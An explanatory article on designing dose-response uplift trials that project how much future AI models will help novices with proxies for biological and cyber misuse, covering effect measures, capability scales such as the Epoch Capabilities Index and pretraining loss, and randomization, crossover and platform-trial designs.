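# Dose-response trials for projecting how much future AI models will help people do dangerous things

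## What an uplift trial measures and why evaluators want a curve

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people do a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to groups, give one group an AI model and another group only ordinary tools such as web search, and set everyone the same task. Uplift is how much better the group with the model does than the group with ordinary tools. When the concern is misuse, the task stands in for something dangerous, such as part of the work of making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network.

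In a dose-response trial, researchers assign people to several AI models of increasing capability, plot the results against capability, fit a curve, and extend it to models that nobody has built yet. Researchers have run these trials on professional work and political persuasion. For biology and cyberattack, they have mostly run a simpler experiment that compares people with AI access to people without it.

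AI companies have tied some of their safety commitments to uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and that Anthropic and Google have made similar promises. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what a person would have had without the model, so a model that recites a textbook gives none to someone who already owns the textbook.

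### The parts of a trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this sort in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 novices, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to an AI arm and 76 to a control arm (an arm is a group of participants assigned the same condition). The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks.

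People differ in skill, patience and ability to get useful answers from a chatbot. If participants could choose whether to use AI, the more enthusiastic ones would probably choose it, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of enthusiasm. Random assignment spreads these differences across the arms, including those that researchers didn't think to measure.

The control arm could use the internet. This comparison is demanding but right, since a novice who succeeds with an AI model might also have succeeded with a search engine. It is also hard to keep the control arm from using AI. Active Site blocked AI tools on the participants' laptops and on the network, including the AI summaries that search engines now show, and kept the two arms in separate rooms. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control arm reported occasionally using AI.

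Other teams give their control arms different resources. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift trials and heard of control arms that had basic web search, specialist software or even human experts to consult. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what the control arm could use.

Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, so the task has to be a safe substitute that requires similar skills. This substitution is the weakest part of a trial as evidence about real misuse. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on others. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that results on a substitute task predict results on other, similar tasks with an R² (the share of variation that the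 prediction accounts for) above 0.25. That is a low bar, since a task could meet it with almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

The last step is scoring. Active Site set a success criterion for each task, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which arm a sample came from. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, and no design can hide that, so part of any uplift may come from what people expect AI to do for them.

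Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition in which the AI model attempts the task alone. This helps distinguish real collaboration from cases where the person merely passes on the model's finished answer.

### Three ways to express one result

Suppose that 10 of the 100 people in a control arm succeed at a task, and 25 of the 100 people in the AI arm do. Researchers commonly report such a result in three ways.

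The **risk difference** is the success rate in the AI arm minus the rate in the control arm, or 25% − 10% = 15 percentage points. The term "risk" comes from medicine and here means the probability of success. The **risk ratio** is the AI arm's rate divided by the control arm's, or 25% / 10% = 2.5, so success was 2.5 times as common with AI. The **odds ratio** is the odds of success in the AI arm divided by the odds in the control arm, where odds are successes divided by failures. The odds are 25/75, or one third, in the AI arm and 10/90, or one ninth, in the control arm, so the odds ratio is 3.

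The choice looks like bookkeeping until the control arm's success rate changes. Here is the same 15-point gain from three different starting points:

| Control arm, successes per 100 | AI arm, successes per 100 | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 15 points | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 70 | 85 | 15 points | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 15 | 15 points | cannot be calculated | cannot be calculated |

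Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook that people often misread an odds ratio as a risk ratio and so overstate the effect. In the second row, success became 1.2 times as common, but someone who made this mistake would report that it became 2.4 times as common.

The risk ratio and the risk difference also have ceilings. When a tenth of the control arm succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 10 and the difference cannot exceed 90 percentage points, however capable the model. A curve in either measure has to flatten as it nears its limit, even if the models keep improving just as fast.

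Vaccaro and colleagues propose a single headline number for dangerous tasks, the uplift ratio:

U = (performance of humans with AI) / (performance of humans alone)

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it as without it. The ratio works for any score, such as accuracy, speed or a quality rating. When the score is a success rate, the ratio is the risk ratio. It is easy to explain and allows some comparison between tasks with different units.

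The formula for U fails in the case evaluators most want to know about. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, it divides by zero and U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has enabled people to do a task they could not do without it. But a control arm can have no successes by chance. If one novice in twenty could do the task with a search engine, a control arm of 20 people would still contain no successes about 36% of the time. The flag also doesn't show how many people the model helped, since U is infinite whether one person in the AI arm succeeds or all of them do.

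The usual fix for a zero count, which Cochrane describes, is to add one half to each of the four counts of successes and failures before calculating the risk ratio. With 3 successes out of 20 against 0 out of 20, the adjusted risk ratio is 7. With 15 out of 100 against 0 out of 100, it is 31. The success rates are the same in both cases, but the ratio more than quadruples because the second trial is bigger. This makes the risk ratio no use as the vertical axis of a curve. The risk difference is 15 percentage points in both trials, so for hard tasks it is safer to plot that, or the plain success rate in each arm.

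### Why one trial ages quickly

A two-arm trial measures how much specific models help specific people at a specific time, and all of these change.

Luca Righetti helped run the Active Site trial and drew lessons from it in February 2026 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He counted four new frontier models (the most capable of their day) that launched during the trial's eight weeks. The AI arm added two new models partway through, on 7 and 18 August, so its results come from a changing mix of models. By Righetti's account, preparation took the dedicated work of four people for over a year, and the whole project cost $1.9 million. A company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it.

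There is now direct evidence that such a result becomes outdated as models improve. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. They infer that new trials could find greater uplift. That seems right, but the inference is based on the quality of the advice, and a novice may still fail to carry out better advice.

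Evaluators cannot simply rerun the old trial on a new model either. They need fresh participants, and by then people have had more practice with AI. The control arm may also become hard to fill. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that growing numbers of software developers declined to join a trial because they did not want to work without AI. This probably lowered the estimated benefit of AI, presumably because the people who gain most from it were the ones who declined. A trial that compares models with one another has less of this problem, since most of its participants get some AI model, although an old and clumsy model might also put people off.

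Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are quick to run on each new model. While models scored below human experts, a company could cite the scores to help rule out serious risk. Righetti argues that this no longer works. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A score that high cannot rule out serious risk, but it does not establish it either. In the Active Site trial, which included o3, novices with AI completed the core sequence of tasks no more often than novices with the internet alone.

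Righetti proposes regular in-depth trials alongside the benchmarks, perhaps two a year at first and more later. Companies would keep benchmarking every release, and the trials would show whether the benchmark scores still track what people can do. This works only if release decisions are meaningfully reversible. If a trial finds a problem in a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable in the meantime. The argument fails for releases that can't be undone, such as a model that anyone can download. It also fails if the stakes are too high or the wait for the next trial is too long.

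Two trials a year would still leave most models without one, because four launches in eight weeks is a rate of about thirteen in six months. In a footnote, Righetti imagines a more ambitious "continuous" trial for periods that demand constant evidence. It would keep recruiting participants and measure how they perform as new models come out. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and Righetti says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. But even a continuous trial can only measure a model that already exists. A company needs an estimate before it decides whether to train the next model or how soon its safeguards have to be ready.

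### From a comparison to a curve

Drug trials can serve as a model. Researchers give different groups of patients different doses and plot the effect against the dose. The FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), a guideline that the US drug regulator developed with its European and Japanese counterparts, explains how such a curve helps doctors choose a starting dose and recognise the dose beyond which more of the drug brings no added benefit. Companies that lacked this information often marketed drugs at excessive doses. According to the guideline, the best evidence comes from trials designed to compare several doses. Comparing separate single-dose trials is usually unsatisfactory because they differ in many ways besides the dose. Comparing last year's uplift trial with this year's has the same problem.

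In a dose-response uplift trial, the dose is the capability of the model that a participant is assigned. Hong and colleagues use "dose-response" differently, to refer to how much a participant uses the models. On the one task they checked, participants in the AI arm who used the models more heavily did not do significantly better, and Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against "a simple dose-response relationship". The estimate was imprecise (an odds ratio of 1.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73). More importantly, participants chose how much to use AI, and someone who is stuck may well ask more questions. The FDA guideline describes the same problem in medicine. When doctors raise the dose until a patient responds, the patients who respond poorly end up on the highest doses, so higher doses appear to work less well. A flat relation between amount of use and success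 is therefore almost no evidence about whether a more capable model would help people more. To find that out, researchers have to assign the models at random.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a small, harmless example of an uplift trial. In this pilot, participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The dose here is the model's capability, and the pilot tested only two doses. Two points always fit a straight line, so they cannot show whether the next step up in capability would bring a larger gain, a smaller one or none.

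Testing more models would show the shape of the curve, but evaluators would still have a much harder job than doctors. Doctors mostly use a dose-response curve to estimate effects between doses already tested, and they measure those doses in milligrams. Evaluators want to extrapolate to models that do not exist yet, along a scale of capability that they have to construct themselves. The question is whether a curve fitted to existing models can reliably predict the uplift from the next ones.

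## Placing AI models on a capability scale

Capability has no natural unit like the milligram, so evaluators have to choose a number to represent it. They could use a measure such as training compute, release date, scores on one or many benchmarks, or how well a model predicts text. A good measure puts the models in the right order and spaces them sensibly. For projection, evaluators also need to be able to estimate it for models that don't exist yet.

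### Compute and release date

Researchers who studied professional work fitted curves against training compute and against release date. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Both measures are attractive because they are available in advance. A company sets its compute budget before training starts, and nobody has to forecast a future date.

Capability also rises fairly regularly with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's overall benchmark ability grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of its training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of ability. But training methods keep improving. The paper's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to a fiftyfold one. At the central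 rate, two models trained with equal compute two years apart would sit at the same point on a compute axis, but the newer one would perform as if it had been trained with 36 times as much. Post-training adds further differences between models with equal compute.

Outsiders often don't know how much compute was used to train a model. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including ones at the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute. An axis built from outsiders' guesses would have put those models too far to the right.

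Release date combines everything that improves with time, and it hides how much models released around the same time can differ. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined benchmark score from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 162. GPT-5.5 Instant, released twelve days later, scores 144. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so this 18-point gap is more than a year's progress. Date is a reasonable axis only if a trial uses the best model available at each date.

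### Single benchmarks, general and biological

A benchmark score measures capability more directly, but only over a limited range. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both do very well on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Benchmark scores are also poorly suited to extrapolation because they cannot exceed 100%.

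METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. This avoids the 100% ceiling because tasks can always get longer. But multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

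A biology benchmark is the natural choice for a biology trial because its questions are closest to the task, but saturation is already a serious problem. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research institute, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about successive generations of models, though some tasks at the frontier still distinguish between them. ("Dual-use" biology has both peaceful and harmful applications.) Recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

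An average over all the tasks would hide much of this. Suppose every model solves the same 80 tasks on a 100-task benchmark, and a new model doubles the number solved among the other 20, from 5 to 10. The average rises only from 85% to 90%. Evaluators who want a biological axis should build it from the tasks that still separate models, and expect to replace those tasks as newer models solve them. RAND's link between the hard tasks and real-world risk is theoretical, and a high benchmark score, such as o3's in virology, need not mean uplift in the laboratory, as the Active Site trial illustrates.

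Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift with a regression on many benchmark scores that fits a separate weight for each. This would need uplift results for a lot of models. With six models and six weights, the regression can fit the results perfectly whatever the true relationship between the benchmarks and uplift. A trial with few models therefore needs a single score that someone has already built from many benchmarks.

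### Building one score from many benchmarks

The obstacle is that different models take different tests. Ho and colleagues get around it with a formula that gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

predicted score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. As ability rises above difficulty, the predicted score rises towards 100%. The slope sets how fast the score rises, and is lower for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks.

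Suppose model X took only benchmark A and scored 50%, while model Z took only benchmark B and also scored 50%. Their scores aren't directly comparable, but model Y took both benchmarks and scored 88% on A and 12% on B. Let A be the reference, with difficulty 0, and let both slopes be 1. X then has an ability of 0. Y has an ability of 2, because σ(2) = 0.88. B's difficulty is 2 units above Y's ability, because Y scored 12% on B and σ(−2) = 0.12, so B has a difficulty of 4. Z scored 50% on B, so Z's ability is also 4.

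| Model | Ability | Score on A (difficulty 0) | Score on B (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 50% | 2% (predicted) |
| Y | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Z | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 50% |

The example also shows the problem with using one benchmark as the axis. Y is exactly halfway between X and Z in ability, but the step from X to Y looks almost four times as big as the step from Y to Z on benchmark A alone, and about a quarter as big on benchmark B alone.

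Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the benchmarks together. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty for extreme values.

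Many sets of numbers would fit equally well. For instance, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues choose one set by fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and only differences between models are meaningful.

The fit does not use dates or compute, so it does not assume any trend over time. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the top score at 2.65, and extending the line by three years gives about 4.4 by October 2028. They translate this forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the extrapolation naive because slower growth in compute could slow progress and AI help with AI research could speed it up.

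A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model's place on the scale may not reflect how much it helps a novice in a laboratory. Equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in ability only if the S-shaped formula is right.

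### The index in 2026

Epoch AI maintains the ECI with this approach, on a rescaled range where Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores 130 and GPT-5 always scores 150. These are some of the models that led the index when they came out:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
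| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

The intervals matter when choosing models for a trial. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, the two models in METR's pilot, score 155 and 162, and their intervals don't overlap. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are less than a point apart, with intervals several points wide, so a trial that used both would in effect have two arms at the same dose.

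A future model's score has to come from extending the past trend, which has already steepened once. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), and by 14 points a year after that. Extending the older trend to mid-November 2026 gives a score of about 146. Extending the newer one, which Epoch AI fitted to 13 leading models up to June 2026, gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174.

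The best model in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The newer trend line was much more accurate than the older one, but after five months it was still 6 points too low, or about five months of progress at its own rate. A little of the gap may come from Epoch AI's 2026 change to how it estimates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. By late November the frontier trend was 16.6 points a year (Ivanov, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*).

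The frontier trend also combines companies whose progress sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread, argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not show a similar doubling of pace until late 2025. A trial that used one company's models would therefore need that company's own trend to forecast its next model. Epoch AI also tracked progress on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and found no speed-up, since a single straight line fitted the results best. One possible reason is that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions.

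### The debate over pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of data. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measurement with the logarithm undone.

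Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models on this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. The post gave the loss of OpenAI's own models as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, even Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who mostly argues against relying on loss, says that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

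The trend in pretraining loss over time is less dependable. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at METR analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Explanations for the fast stretch differ. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by putting two years of research into practice at once. If so, the fast stretch may end when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits it had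 little unseen data to test on.

The capability indices, including the ECI, did not show the same break. Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR researchers hypothesize that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. An evaluator checking in late 2026 whether progress had suddenly accelerated would have reached a different conclusion depending on which of the two scales they used.

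Anthropic's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists two more: developers can shift a model's loss by changing how they train or test it, and a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The first two objections matter for anyone drawing a dose-response curve, while the third concerns regulation.

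The evidence for the main objection is strong. GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. In the figures that oaoage reproduces, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a capability score 12 points lower. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the ECI rose from 126 to 153. If a trial had included both models and found a large difference in uplift, a graph of uplift against loss would show a nearly vertical line.

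Ivanov tried to measure the capability gains that loss doesn't capture, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights from January 2025 to July 2026. At a fixed loss, ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the pace of the best downloadable models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. Each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the loss curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A determined company could also fake a bad score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be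 extremely capable.

People in an uplift trial use the finished model, after reinforcement learning, so loss is the wrong main axis. It may be more useful for estimating a combined score early. Ivanov's equation estimates a model's ECI from its loss and release date, and accounts for 90% of the variation among the 19 models. A company that knew the loss of its next model could fit a similar equation to its own data, though a good fit to past models doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for the next one.

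### The same results on different axes

Suppose a trial tests five models and finds that uplift, measured as a risk difference, rises by 5 percentage points from each model to the next. All the numbers here are invented.

| Model | Uplift (points) | Combined score | Months since first release | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 130 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 135 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 15 | 140 | 20 | 45 |
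| D | 20 | 145 | 24 | 135 |
| E | 25 | 150 | 28 | 405 |

Uplift rises in a straight line when plotted against the combined score, by one point for each point of score. Against release date, it rises by half a point a month up to model C and by one and a quarter points a month after that. Against the time horizon in minutes, the curve flattens, with the first 5 points of extra uplift taking 10 more minutes of time horizon and the last 5 taking 270. Plotting uplift against the logarithm of the minutes makes the line straight again.

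Every version of the graph plots the same results from the same participants. The upward bend appears because developers released better models more quickly. A reader might conclude from that graph alone that people had reached a tipping point in what they could do with AI, or from the graph against minutes alone that better models had nearly stopped helping.

The choice of axis also changes the projection. Say the next model is due 12 months after E. A straight line fitted to release date predicts an uplift of about 31 points. If the combined score keeps rising at its recent pace of 15 points a year, the next model will score 165, and the line fitted to the combined score predicts an uplift of 40 points.

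The choice of scale matters much less between models the trial has already tested than beyond the last one, because any reasonable curve has to pass near the tested results. Evaluators can't tell from the data which scale is right for projecting past the last model. They should commit to one before they see any results, because some scale will turn any set of results that rises from model to model into a straight line.

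## Assigning participants to models

The points on a dose-response curve should differ only in the model that participants used. If one model's users are more skilled than another's, work with better software, or take part six months later, the curve partly reflects those differences. Researchers can prevent most of this by assigning participants carefully, but in biology and cyberattack trials they have so far taken only some of the necessary steps.

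### The protocol

Researchers first choose several models spread along the capability scale and fix the exact version of each. This is hard because companies often change a model without announcing it. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed was designing a cybersecurity trial when the trial's model began refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered 16 trials, with a median of 110 participants. Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems that interviewees described into nine kinds and rated how specific each is to language models. Only one kind, models changing during the trial, got the top rating, which means that earlier randomized trials offer little or no precedent for it.

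In a two-arm trial, if the model changes for the whole AI arm at once, the comparison with the control arm is still valid, but it measures the effect of a changing product. In a dose-response trial, a change to one company's model moves one point on the curve but not the others. Researchers therefore need either a company's guarantee that a version will stay fixed or a model they can run themselves. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a trial of penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a computer system), had everyone in its AI arm use version 2.1.278 of the coding agent Claude Code, running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and no other AI assistant.

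Each participant keeps one model for the whole trial, and researchers block access to the others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that control participants may use commercial AI tools "after hours". In a trial with several arms, cheating will probably be most common in the arms with the weakest models, because those participants have the most reason to look for a better one. This flattens the dose-response curve. Suppose the true success rate is 20% with the weakest model and 50% with the strongest. If a fifth of the people in the weakest arm secretly use the strongest model, that arm's success rate rises to 26%, and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 24.

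The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested monitoring AI use, keeping the trial arms separate, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Pay also affects the incentive to cheat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes an online biology trial in which most people doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for success, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to try hard. Real attackers want to succeed, so it is probably better for misuse trials to pay for success and spend more on enforcement.

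The trial also needs an arm with no AI. Without one, researchers learn how much better one model is than another, but not how much any of them helps. If 30%, 40% and 50% of people succeed with three models and 10% succeed without AI, even the weakest model gives an uplift of 20 percentage points. If 35% succeed without AI, the weakest model lowers people's success rate. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing people who use one model with people who use its successor. This avoids asking people to work without AI, which they are increasingly reluctant to do, but it measures only the slope of the curve and not its height. The control arm has no natural place on the capability axis, since a score of zero on a combined index doesn't mean "no AI". Researchers can instead draw its result as a horizontal line and measure each model's uplift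 from there.

Randomization works best within skill levels. Researchers sort participants into groups of similar skill, then divide each group evenly and at random among the arms. Simple randomization balances skill only on average, and when a trial has many arms, each arm is small and can easily end up unbalanced. If 50 of 150 participants are skilled and researchers fill six arms of 25 at random, each arm gets about 8 skilled people on average. But the arm with the most will typically have about six more than the arm with the fewest, and on a graph, the resulting difference in performance looks like an effect of the model.

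Hong and colleagues sorted participants only by whether they preferred morning or afternoon sessions, for logistical reasons. In the AI arm, 12 people had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 in the control arm. That difference could easily have arisen by chance, but it can still affect the results. Nonverbal reasoning might have been a better basis for sorting, because people in the control arm who scored higher on it were more likely to succeed at growing cells.

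Experience with AI is also worth balancing across arms. Someone at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably get little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. *Beyond Automation* paired its 40 participants mainly by penetration-testing experience and secondarily by AI experience, then split each pair at random. For a trial with six arms, researchers would form groups of six similar people instead of pairs.

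Zhang and colleagues note that language models have no placebo. But researchers can hide which model a person has, so an old model is perhaps the nearest thing to one. Someone who knows their model is two years old may stop asking it questions, and someone who knows theirs is the newest may trust its mistakes. Removing the name from the screen isn't enough, because a model may identify itself when asked, so researchers can also instruct it not to. At the end, they can ask participants to guess which model they had. If many guess correctly, the model's identity may not have been well hidden, although people may also guess correctly just because a strong model helped them a lot.

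All the models should also run in the same interface, with the same tools and usage limits. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that people with 2025 chatbots almost never completed the harder challenges. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then reported that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with little human help. The second study used newer models, but its software could also run commands itself, which left the person with almost nothing to do. Fitting one curve to both results would attribute the whole improvement to more capable models, including any part that came from the software.

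If every arm uses the same plain chat window, participants assigned to the newest models may lack the tools that make those models useful, so the curve may understate what people can do with them. Researchers have to decide whether to measure each model alone or with the best tools of its day, and apply that choice in every arm.

Finally, all the arms should run at the same time, because people get better at using AI, search engines change, and staff get better at running the trial. When the arms run together, these changes affect all of them.

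### One model per person or several in turn

The protocol so far gives each person one model. In a crossover trial, each person works under several conditions in turn. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) used this design in a trial where people tried to fix security flaws in software. Each participant worked on two of the evaluation problems manually and two with an AI assistant, with 30 minutes for each. The researchers rotated the assignments so that some participants did each problem manually and others did it with AI.

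The attraction is that people serve as their own comparison, so differences in talent largely cancel out. Let σ² be the variance of people's scores and ρ the correlation between one person's scores under two models. If N people each use one of two models, half on each, the variance of the estimated difference is 4σ²/N. If M people each use both models, it is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/M. The two designs are equally precise when

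M / N = (1 − ρ) / 2

With a correlation of 0.5, the crossover needs a quarter as many people. Each person does two tasks instead of one, so the crossover needs half as many task sessions.

With four models, researchers can divide participants into four groups and rotate the models like this:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A | D |
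| Group 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Group 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every model appears once with each task, so an easy task can't make one model look good. Every model also comes immediately after each of the others exactly once.

This arrangement balances ordinary practice, but it can't remove carry-over, which is the lasting effect of one condition on the next. A novice who works with the strongest model first may learn a good method and then use it with the weakest model, improving that model's results. A novice who starts with the weakest model carries over less to the strongest, so the measured curve is too flat. In drug trials, doctors can wait for one drug to leave the body before giving the next, but researchers can't make people forget what they have learned. Giving participants a new task each time helps, because an engineer who has already seen a task does much better on it, as the LessWrong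 post points out. But new tasks don't prevent carry-over of general skills, such as handling a pipette or writing a good prompt.

Zhang and colleagues used both designs. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between AI and no AI on successive tasks over two months, while 47 with science or engineering backgrounds each worked under a single condition.

A crossover suits short tasks that draw on skills people already have. It doesn't suit trials of whether novices can learn laboratory work, because learning is what the researchers want to measure. It would also take too long, since five models at eight weeks each would keep participants in the laboratory for 40 weeks. If researchers do use a crossover, they can check for carry-over by analysing the first session alone. Nobody has used another model by then, so the session is in effect a small trial with one model per person.

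### Adding models while a trial runs

Medicine already uses platform trials to handle frequent new treatments. In these trials, treatments can join and leave while the trial continues, and all share one control arm. *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* explains that adding an arm takes less time and money than starting a new trial. Sharing the control arm also means fewer people have to go without treatment. The "continuous" uplift trial that Luca Righetti imagines would work much the same way.

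When a model joins a trial late, researchers must decide which control participants to compare it with. If the model enters in July, its concurrent controls are the people assigned to the control arm from July onwards, while the model is available. People assigned to the control arm before July are non-concurrent controls. They could not have been assigned to the new model, so randomization did not make them comparable to the people who were.

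*Developing generic templates to shape the future*, on platform trials, lists what can change over time, including the patients, the standard of care and how researchers assess results. All three have counterparts in an uplift trial: later volunteers have more practice with AI, ordinary web search improves, and scorers may become stricter or more lenient.

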